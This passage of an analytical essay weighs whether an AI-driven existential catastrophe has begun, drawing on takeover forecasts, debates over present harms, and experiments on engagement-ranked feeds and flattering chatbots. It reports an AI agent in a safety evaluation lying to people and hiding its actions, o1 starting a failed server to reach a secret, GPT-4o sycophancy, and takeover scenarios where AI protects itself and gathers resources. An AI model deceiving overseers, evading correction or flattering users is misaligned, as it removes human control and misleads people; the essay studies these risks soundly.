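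Whyte's account resembles gradual disempowerment. The Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, used to change their institutions with the seasons, so that different clans, bands or villages held authority at different times of year. American settlers claimed the land, tried to end this system by law and dismissed the leadership of women. Whyte says the United States now dominates the Anishinaabe's collective agency, and that most Americans have never heard of them. So a more powerful society can take control of another people's future without most of its own citizens noticing. That makes a slow loss of control to AI easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that one has begun.

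Whether an event is existential under Greaves's formula depends on whose future $V$ measures. $V$ is the value of humanity's future, but it could instead be the value of one people's future. An event that removes 95% of that value is existential for that people, even with the threshold at 90%. The same event might remove less than a thousandth of the value of humanity's future, and then it would not be existential for humanity.

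Without using the word "existential", Whyte and Bostrom could agree about what happened to the Potawatomi and that humanity as a whole still has a future. They might still disagree about values, because they could differ on how much the end of one people's world matters compared with the end of everyone's. Someone who adds up the value of all future lives will rank the second loss far higher, while someone who thinks nothing can replace a people's way of life may reject adding up value at all.

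Part of the loss was not permanent. Some Anishinaabe communities founded their own nations in Oklahoma and Kansas, and Whyte describes Indigenous people who ask what their ancestors and descendants would want them to do now. But the deaths were permanent, and the scholars Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, whom Whyte quotes, put the number of Indigenous people lost in the Americas at 50 million.

### Harms that people can already document

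In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned that AI might take over. CNN asked him about Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI group until she left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. (Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) Hinton said her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

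The harms that Gebru and her colleagues warned about are well documented. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found error rates in facial-analysis software of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial-recognition match and held her for 11 hours. Content moderators in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.32 an hour, reported severe trauma from the material they had to review for ChatGPT.

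Hinton's remark angered many of the people who had raised these problems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the messaging app, responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She heard it as "Those aren't existential to me." In her view, AI's present harms fall mostly on groups such as Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, while a wealthy investor in AI companies feels threatened only by a machine that might take away his power. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, made a similar point to Rolling Stone India. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset Hinton hadn't spoken out while he had influence at Google.

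These replies may explain why people notice different dangers, but a forecast isn't wrong just because the person making it is rich or stayed silent earlier.

When the magazine asked Hinton whether he stood by his remark, he restated it without the disputed word. He said that being replaced as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, although these are happening now and people need to confront them urgently. The disagreement remains. Whittaker thinks that superintelligence is mostly made up and that people can still unplug the servers. For her, the real danger is that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. She and Hinton disagree about how likely it is that machines will overpower people, and so about what to work on first. (Whittaker also says there is no evidence that these models are conscious, but the takeover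 scenario doesn't require consciousness.)

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of arguments. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into facts, forecasts, definitions, causes and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and judged 82% of the pairs incompatible. The speakers differed mainly over forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

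When guests discussed AI's effect on human relationships, only 26% of the pairs were incompatible, and definitions and values played a larger part. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the good people were trying to measure. Their disagreement resembles Krook's with someone who cares only about how well lives go. The guests on one technology podcast don't represent the whole debate, but the results suggest that agreeing on what "existential" means would do little to settle the argument about takeover.

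In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) sorts risks by evidence into "observable" ones, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, and "speculative" ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. El Louadi argues that nobody has seen an AI keep improving itself without human help in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good predicted it. El Louadi also argues that talk of existential risk mainly serves to hide the growing power of a few companies.

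The division is less clear than it looks. The main figure for job losses in Level 1, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast, not a count of jobs already lost. People also can't prepare for human extinction after observing it. Beforehand, they can observe only the steps that might lead to it. El Louadi's chart of falling model error shows no acceleration up to 2025, but El Louadi accepts that this doesn't rule out acceleration later.

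None of this weakens the argument against concentrated power, because someone could expect a superintelligence within five years and still agree with Whittaker that a few companies shouldn't control it.

### What permanence adds

Writers on every side use "existential" loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, applies the word variously to lethal weapons, harm to individuals and structural violence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worries about existential risk, appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. The paper proposes using "existential risk" mainly for the risk of human extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction.

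This would make the word clearer, but it would exclude some cases that the philosophers had good reasons to include. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship rules for ever, but humanity need not die out. Krook's guardianship would be another such case if it could never end. Parfit's survivors mattered so much because they could start again, which people under a permanent dictatorship can't do.

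Broadening the word has a different cost, because it invites an argument like this one:

1. Existential threats deserve priority over almost everything else.
2. AI's effect on people's judgement is an existential threat.
3. So AI's effect on people's judgement deserves priority over almost everything else.

Each of the first two lines is plausible by itself, but "existential" means something different in each. Line 1 is about the permanent loss of almost everything humanity could achieve. Line 2, in Eisikovits's sense, is about the loss of skills that people might recover. Krook mentions a student who relied so much on autocorrect that they could no longer spell, but that student could learn again.

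The strict meaning can mislead people too, because "not existential" can sound like "not serious" and make a wrongful arrest seem minor. Nobody needs the word "existential" to explain why it was wrong to hold a pregnant woman for a crime she didn't commit. It is clearer to say what people would lose, who would lose it and whether they could get it back. Anyone who claims that the catastrophe is already underway then has to show that people can't get back what they are losing. Documented harms such as biased software and wrongful arrests don't show this, because people can correct software and change how the police use it.

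### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

A more practical complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article about how societies assess risk, disputes the editorial and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". El Louadi adds that such narratives let large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and that people come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse.

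Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harm. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

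Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increase in worry. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so have executives in many other industries, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down risks. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their reputation. In 2024, Google withdrew an image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That same year, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

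The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so more for one problem means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that laws about present AI could also reduce future risk. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, present harms are part of the route to catastrophe, which is another reason to doubt that the two concerns must compete. But Swoboda and colleagues concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, removing biased text from training data might reduce present harm but do little to prevent a takeover.

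They are right that critics have rarely shown cause and effect. Their own examples have a similar weakness. California passed laws on deepfakes, but that doesn't show how many it would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

Experiments can test cause and effect, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three, with 10,800 people in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, on one of three topics: AI as an existential threat,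 its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, those headlines should have lowered their ratings of these harms. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

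| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, and after they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which is the best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. But the third study was larger and found a small rise instead. In that study, people in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

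The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. The experiments found no consistent distraction, but they can't rule out a small amount. Hoes said more carefully in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Other evidence suggests that the risk of extinction holds the public's attention less than the critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for an advocacy group, argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public action. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, people who worry about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

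Most of the distraction argument, however, is about people with power. Participants in these experiments could rate both kinds of risk highly without giving anything up, but legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI research, half of it on bias. Its staff become more worried about extinction and move $2 million out of the bias programme. They might all still give bias the same rating as before, and a survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would find no distraction.

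Legislators also hear from lobbyists and colleagues for years, which is very different from reading five headlines once. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, but asking officials for their views can't show how talk of extinction affected their decisions. To test that, researchers could brief randomly chosen legislators on existential risk and then compare the bills they sponsor with those of colleagues who weren't briefed. For funders, researchers could track the grants they make.

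## The case that the catastrophe still lies ahead

Some people who fear extinction talk to politicians about job losses or deepfakes instead, because they expect to be taken more seriously. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this backfires because listeners can tell when a speaker is mainly worried about something else. He makes the argument in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many officials also take the risk of extinction seriously. At one dinner, when guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself until it can kill everyone, which he thought might exist within three years.

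Soares agrees that job losses and bioterrorism are real problems, but argues that solving them takes very different measures from stopping companies building a superintelligence. A country could therefore solve both and still face an AI takeover. Someone who reasons this way will also reject the claim that the catastrophe has already begun. Present harms may be terrible, but on this view they differ in kind from an existential catastrophe, because today's feeds aren't trying to take control and people can still recover from what the feeds have done. Companies are also now building AI that is far more capable than a feed.

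### Two forecasts of takeover

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They argue that companies train AI to succeed at hard tasks, and that this training produces systems with their own goals, which may not be the ones their makers intended. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would protect itself and gather resources, as in the standard takeover scenario. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, concludes that the book proves less than it claims because it relies on two implicit premises that it barely argues for.

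Paul Christiano's alarm is less predictable, because he long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His 2019 essay described a slow catastrophe, but by September 2026 he was warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

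That November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and even the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that even if nobody did, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

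In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down, and he didn't think any single current method had better than even odds of keeping it under control.

These numbers are one person's judgement, and Christiano recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. But people can think the catastrophe lies ahead without sharing his estimates or the near-certainty in the book's title. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing control next year must think that people are still in control now.

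### What a feed doesn't do

In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI "wants" something, whether or not it has feelings, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. A chess program does this within a game. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another.

A feed hardly resists correction at all. When Facebook cut the weight on reshares, the ranking software sorted posts by the new weight and did nothing to restore the old one. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, quotes a threshold that Anthropic associates with much more dangerous AI, and no feed comes close to meeting it. A system that met it would be "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" indefinitely in the real world.

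The company that owns the feed does resist change, but governments can still restrain it, as Meta found in Europe. They couldn't restrain a superintelligence that had taken over.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that wanting, in their sense, comes with skill. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the reasoning. A long real-world task involves many obstacles, and a system that keeps succeeding in spite of them must be steering towards some result. The essay treats this as a matter of degree, so an AI can be partly goal-directed.

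An AI that can plan doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own. A travel agent can plan a customer's holiday in Norway without wanting to go there, and an AI might pursue any goal that users give it and then stop. But an AI that carries out its plans has to deal with whatever gets in the way, including people.

### Errors that people can still correct

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary engineering, in which someone who builds a faulty toaster can build another, from projects that allow no second try. His clearest example is Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars. Nobody could go there to repair it, so engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software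 that pointed the antenna, so the probe could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

So far, companies have largely been able to change feeds that cause harm. YouTube replaced its click-based ranking, and nothing about the old ranking prevented the change. Some losses are permanent, such as the death of a teenager, but to destroy humanity's potential, the damage would have to outlast everyone now using the feeds. Even if experiments found effects that last for years, later generations could still escape them.

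Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that people can learn from experiments on weaker AI before they build one that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that they can learn something but doubts that they can learn enough, because a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The commenters are right that the disagreement is one of degree, and historical analogies can't settle how much of what people learn from weaker AI will apply to stronger AI. If a lot does, today's flattering chatbots are useful practice as well as a harm.

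### What companies are building now

A feed that never becomes more capable may never threaten human control, but AI companies are building more than feeds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another of the book's supplements, that companies will keep trying to build AI that can solve bigger problems, and that this will make it more driven. They point to o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI had trained on general puzzle-solving rather than hacking. In one security test, the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and make it print the secret text.

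By late 2026 the evidence was stronger. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports that Christiano changed his view partly because systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can often check the answers. These results are therefore better evidence of how well AI reasons than of whether it could run an economy or defeat an army.

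Christiano's other example bears more directly on control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes Christiano's account of a recent safety evaluation in which an AI agent found that people stood in the way of its task, lied to them and tried to hide what it had done. People had given the agent its task, and evaluators discovered the deception, so the case is evidence about how agents may behave, not about whether they could overcome human control. The agent's behavior still differs from that of Facebook's ranking programs, which never lied to the company's engineers to protect their weights.

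Researchers disagree about how soon AI will be more competent than any human expert. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Both concluded that the world needs a plan. Even a 20% chance within about two years is a strong reason to treat future systems as a separate problem from feeds.

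### Models that imitate people

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) accept much less of the classic argument. They describe it as treating an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which would leave room for humans. But language models learn by imitating human writing, mostly behave as if they had roughly human goals, and don't seem to maximise anything. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a chatbot that fetches some paperclips and then consumes the world to make sure it counted them correctly.

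They also cite two papers from 2024 that cast doubt on what a powerful AI would do, even if its goals were strange. J. Dmitri Gallow found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought that calling catastrophe the default was a great exaggeration. Salib argued that an AI might decline to build a more capable successor because, like the people who build AI, it couldn't be sure that the system it built would share its goals.

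Salib and Goldstein still think AI could cause a catastrophe. Reasoning models get a second stage of training, which rewards them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien. Because this training rewards whatever works, it might undo some of the human-like behaviour that models learn by imitation. The agent that lied to people in its way did the sort of thing Salib and Goldstein worried about, although humans also often deceive each other to gain an advantage.

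Their second worry is that human-like AI would be dangerous because humans are. Reasonably decent people still fight wars over scarce resources, partly because each side fears what the other will do. Salib and Goldstein expect the same between people and AI. They would give sufficiently capable systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides had more reason to cooperate.

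Like the classic argument, this one puts the danger in the future, but it makes AI seem more like the institutions that Chiang and Stross criticised. A population of clever, fairly human agents competing with people for resources has more in common with a market full of companies than a paperclip maximiser does, since a maximiser is unlike anything people have dealt with before.

### The permanence test

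A harm can make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Suppose engagement-maximising feeds have reduced humanity's chance of a good long-run future from 80% to 70%. They would be a very serious existential risk factor, perhaps worse than many wars, but humanity would still probably have a good future. If they had instead reduced the chance to 1%, the catastrophe would already have happened, even if daily life continued as usual.

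Greaves's formula gives the same verdicts. For simplicity, count a good future as worth 1 and every other future, including extinction, as worth 0. The fall from 80% to 70% then removes this share of what extinction would remove:

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.70}{0.80 - 0} = 12.5\%$$

Greaves considers two thresholds for the loss that would count as an existential catastrophe, 50% and 90%. A fall from 80% to 1% removes almost 99% of the starting figure, which is above both. A fall to 30% would remove 62.5%, so it would count only under the 50% threshold. A loss well below 50% would count under neither.

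The test treats slow and sudden disasters equally, as long as one measures the total loss since a slow process began. Suppose feeds, chatbots and companies together remove a tenth of humanity's remaining chance every year. Someone who judged each year separately would never find a catastrophe, but more than half of the original chance would be gone after seven years, and more than nine tenths after 22 years.

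However, a low chance isn't always a permanent loss. Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes that companies race ahead, and he hopes that governments will make them slow down. It therefore helps to ask for two estimates, one assuming that people carry on as they are and one assuming that they do everything they can. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a good future if people carry on | Chance if they do everything they can |
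|---|---|---|
| Serious decline | 70% | 85% |
| Heading for catastrophe | 5% | 75% |
| Past the point of no return | 1% | 1% |

Daily life could look the same in all three situations. In the second, people can still prevent the catastrophe, but someone who used only the middle column would conclude that it had already happened, since the chance has fallen from 80% to 5%. Claim (b), that the catastrophe has begun and people can still stop it, describes this situation. Claim (a), that it has already happened, requires the third, and neither Russell nor Harari offers evidence for that.

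### Too late before anyone notices

Daily life looks normal, but that is weak evidence against claim (a). Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the one after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk. This might come years before any AI holds political power.

Kokotajlo gives three examples. In one, a company has a superhuman AI that it hasn't released and can't align, and its rivals will soon build and release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that nobody can win a vote to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously.

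The third example comes close to what Harari and Russell say has already happened. Kokotajlo writes that a gradual loss of control may have begun "years ago". Bostrom's 2002 "whimper" also allows for a slow ending, and in Greaves's "Secret lock-in" a resistance movement keeps hoping after it can no longer succeed. So the takeover camp can't dismiss the claim that the catastrophe is already underway just because no AI is giving orders.

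Whether humanity has passed the point of no return depends largely on what "can't" means in these examples. In the first, people may have no way to stop the other companies in time. In the second and third, they could physically switch the machines off but won't agree to do it. If the table's last column covers everything people could physically do, humanity is very unlikely to have passed that point today. If it covers only what they might realistically agree to do, the answer is less clear. But political obstacles change more easily than physical ones. A frightening accident could change voters' minds in a week, but it wouldn't give them back control of a superintelligence.

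A future point of no return might look like ordinary news, such as a report that hackers had stolen an AI company's best model. Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their training methods for now, because their security is too weak to prevent such a theft. After a theft, the company could no longer make the world safer by slowing down, since the thief could keep advancing the model quickly. Christiano also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong.

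### Whether people could recognise it from within

The bad update to Viking 1 mattered so much because it destroyed the means of correcting bad updates. Society's equivalents include elections, courts, a press that can report failures, and engineers who can change a system's target. If a decline is recoverable, some serious attempts to correct it should produce lasting improvements. After a point of no return, even determined attempts should fail or quickly be reversed.

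By this standard the present looks recoverable. Platforms have changed their rankings, and European regulators made Meta change its business. Facebook weakened its "good for the world" ranking to protect engagement, but a law or new management could reverse that choice. Such failures show that people haven't tried hard enough, and it is still unknown what would happen if they did.

A defender of claim (a) has a good answer from Yudkowsky's essay. In the 1930s France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to stop a sudden German attack. The Germans went through the Ardennes forest in 1940, and France fell. French soldiers could win many small fights, but France couldn't restart the war. In the same way, someone can correct one feed after another while humanity loses its future. The dictators in "Secret lock-in" might even permit small reforms to keep the resistance busy.

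Small corrections therefore don't prove that the larger process is reversible, but they are still evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity has passed the point of no return, and that a lasting reform of a large platform is 80% likely if it hasn't and 40% likely if it has. After seeing such a reform, they should lower the 10% to about 5%:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 0.05$$

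If they insist that the reform was equally likely either way, the figure stays at 10%, but then it must also stay at 10% when a reform fails. A claim that fits every possible observation can't gain support from any of them, so it is a mistake to become more confident in it each time a platform behaves badly.

That doesn't make the claim false. In Greaves's story, the regime's inner core knows the truth, and the resistance would be wrong to call the idea meaningless. But it does make the claim less useful for making decisions. Suppose two policies would raise the chance of a good future by 5 and 3 percentage points if it isn't too late, and by nothing if it is. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely to be too late should value them at 2.5 and 1.5 points, so the first policy is still better.

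The belief could reasonably affect a different choice, between protecting the long-run future and helping people now. Relieving someone's pain is worth doing whether or not humanity's potential is lost, so a person who was nearly sure it was lost would have reason to put more effort into relief. But they would need strong evidence first. If they gave up on the long-run future when the world was in fact in the table's second situation, they would be accepting a 5% chance of a good future instead of 75%.

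## What experiments show about engagement-ranked feeds and chatbots

Claim (b), that the catastrophe has begun and people can still stop it, requires that optimising feeds or chatbots for engagement or approval does people large and lasting harm. Researchers have tested on real users whether the harm occurs, how large it is and whether it lasts, mostly by assigning people at random to different versions of a feed or chatbot. The groups are similar at the start, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the version they used.

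### Harm from ranked feeds

The best-known early test, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found no political harm. For three months during the 2020 US election, the researchers moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and left others on the ordinary ranked feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

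Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the ranked feed. This is calculated from figures in the research team's summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), which reports that the ranked-feed group spent 73% more time there each day than the average American user and the chronological-feed group spent 37% more. The chronological feed also reduced uncivil posts in people's Facebook feeds by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%.

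None of this measurably changed people's politics. They knew about as much as before, and their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one, stayed about the same. Two companion experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on eight measures of attitudes. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts, which left polarisation unchanged and made people slightly less informed about the news.

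Meta helped design these experiments but couldn't censor the findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who called the work rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda". A more serious limitation is that nearly everyone who took part had already used a ranked feed for years. If people change little during a short break from the feed, that doesn't show that years of use did no harm, because the effects may persist.

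Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided this problem by switching the ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants already used the chronological feed. The researchers, working without X's help, paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the experiment.

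Among the 1,206 who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. At the end, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who hadn't switched. They were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. The change appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

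The researchers also recorded what the two feeds contained. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often, posts from political activists 27% more often, and conservative posts 20% more often. It isn't clear why the ranked feed showed more conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever got engagement, and that in America in 2023 this happened to be conservative. The preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, could also have mattered, although an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing posts in 2016, before Musk bought the company.

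The shift to the right matters here because software changed people's opinions without anyone asking them. The shift is not in itself a harm, and many conservatives would welcome it. It also differs from what Stuart Russell predicted. He expected feeds to push people towards the extremes of both sides, but Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported.

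The clearest evidence that engagement differs from what people want comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In February 2023, the researchers showed 806 Twitter users posts chosen for them by the platform's ranking, along with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts. They slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but did not prefer the ranked political posts.

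For political posts, the ranking didn't give users what they said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by those stated preferences instead, there was less anger and hostility, but the remaining posts may have reinforced users' existing views more. They asked people how they felt immediately after each post, so their results don't show whether the feelings lasted.

Two experiments have since varied how much hostile material participants saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes one by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, who re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 election campaign. They didn't need X's permission, because participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the posts. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down for ten days made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party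 on a 100-point scale, and moving such posts up made them feel colder.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. Their 9,386 participants used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer between September 2024 and February 2025. Some kept the ordinary feed, and the rest got one of five alternatives:

- posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning moved up;
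- the same change, with insults and outrage also moved down;
- political posts replaced by ones that challenge stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position;
- political posts replaced by ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable;
- extra news from 95 credible sources of varied politics.

Taken together, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly by making people feel less warmly towards their own party. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes.

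Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly: polarisation, time on the platforms and user experience. If the new feeds had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%, but the chance of three or more would be only about 1%, so luck is unlikely to explain all three. The fall in polarisation was statistically the weakest result and could more easily be due to luck, although Piccardi and colleagues found a similar fall.

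### Harm from chatbots trained on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally ran a version of Williams and colleagues' experiment on the public when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was so flattering that it praised absurd business plans and supported people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

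Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on standard tests, users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. Williams and colleagues had described this pattern five months earlier, when their simulated chatbots kept good scores while giving terrible advice. Nobody measured how much the update harmed users. The episode also shows how quickly a company can correct a chatbot when the fault is obvious and customers complain.

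Flattery can also be too mild for anyone to complain about. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 participants each talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own life, and the chatbot either took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make up.

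Participants in these experiments also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Rewarding chatbots for users' approval therefore rewards behaviour that makes quarrels harder to repair. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after a single conversation and didn't check whether they later apologised.

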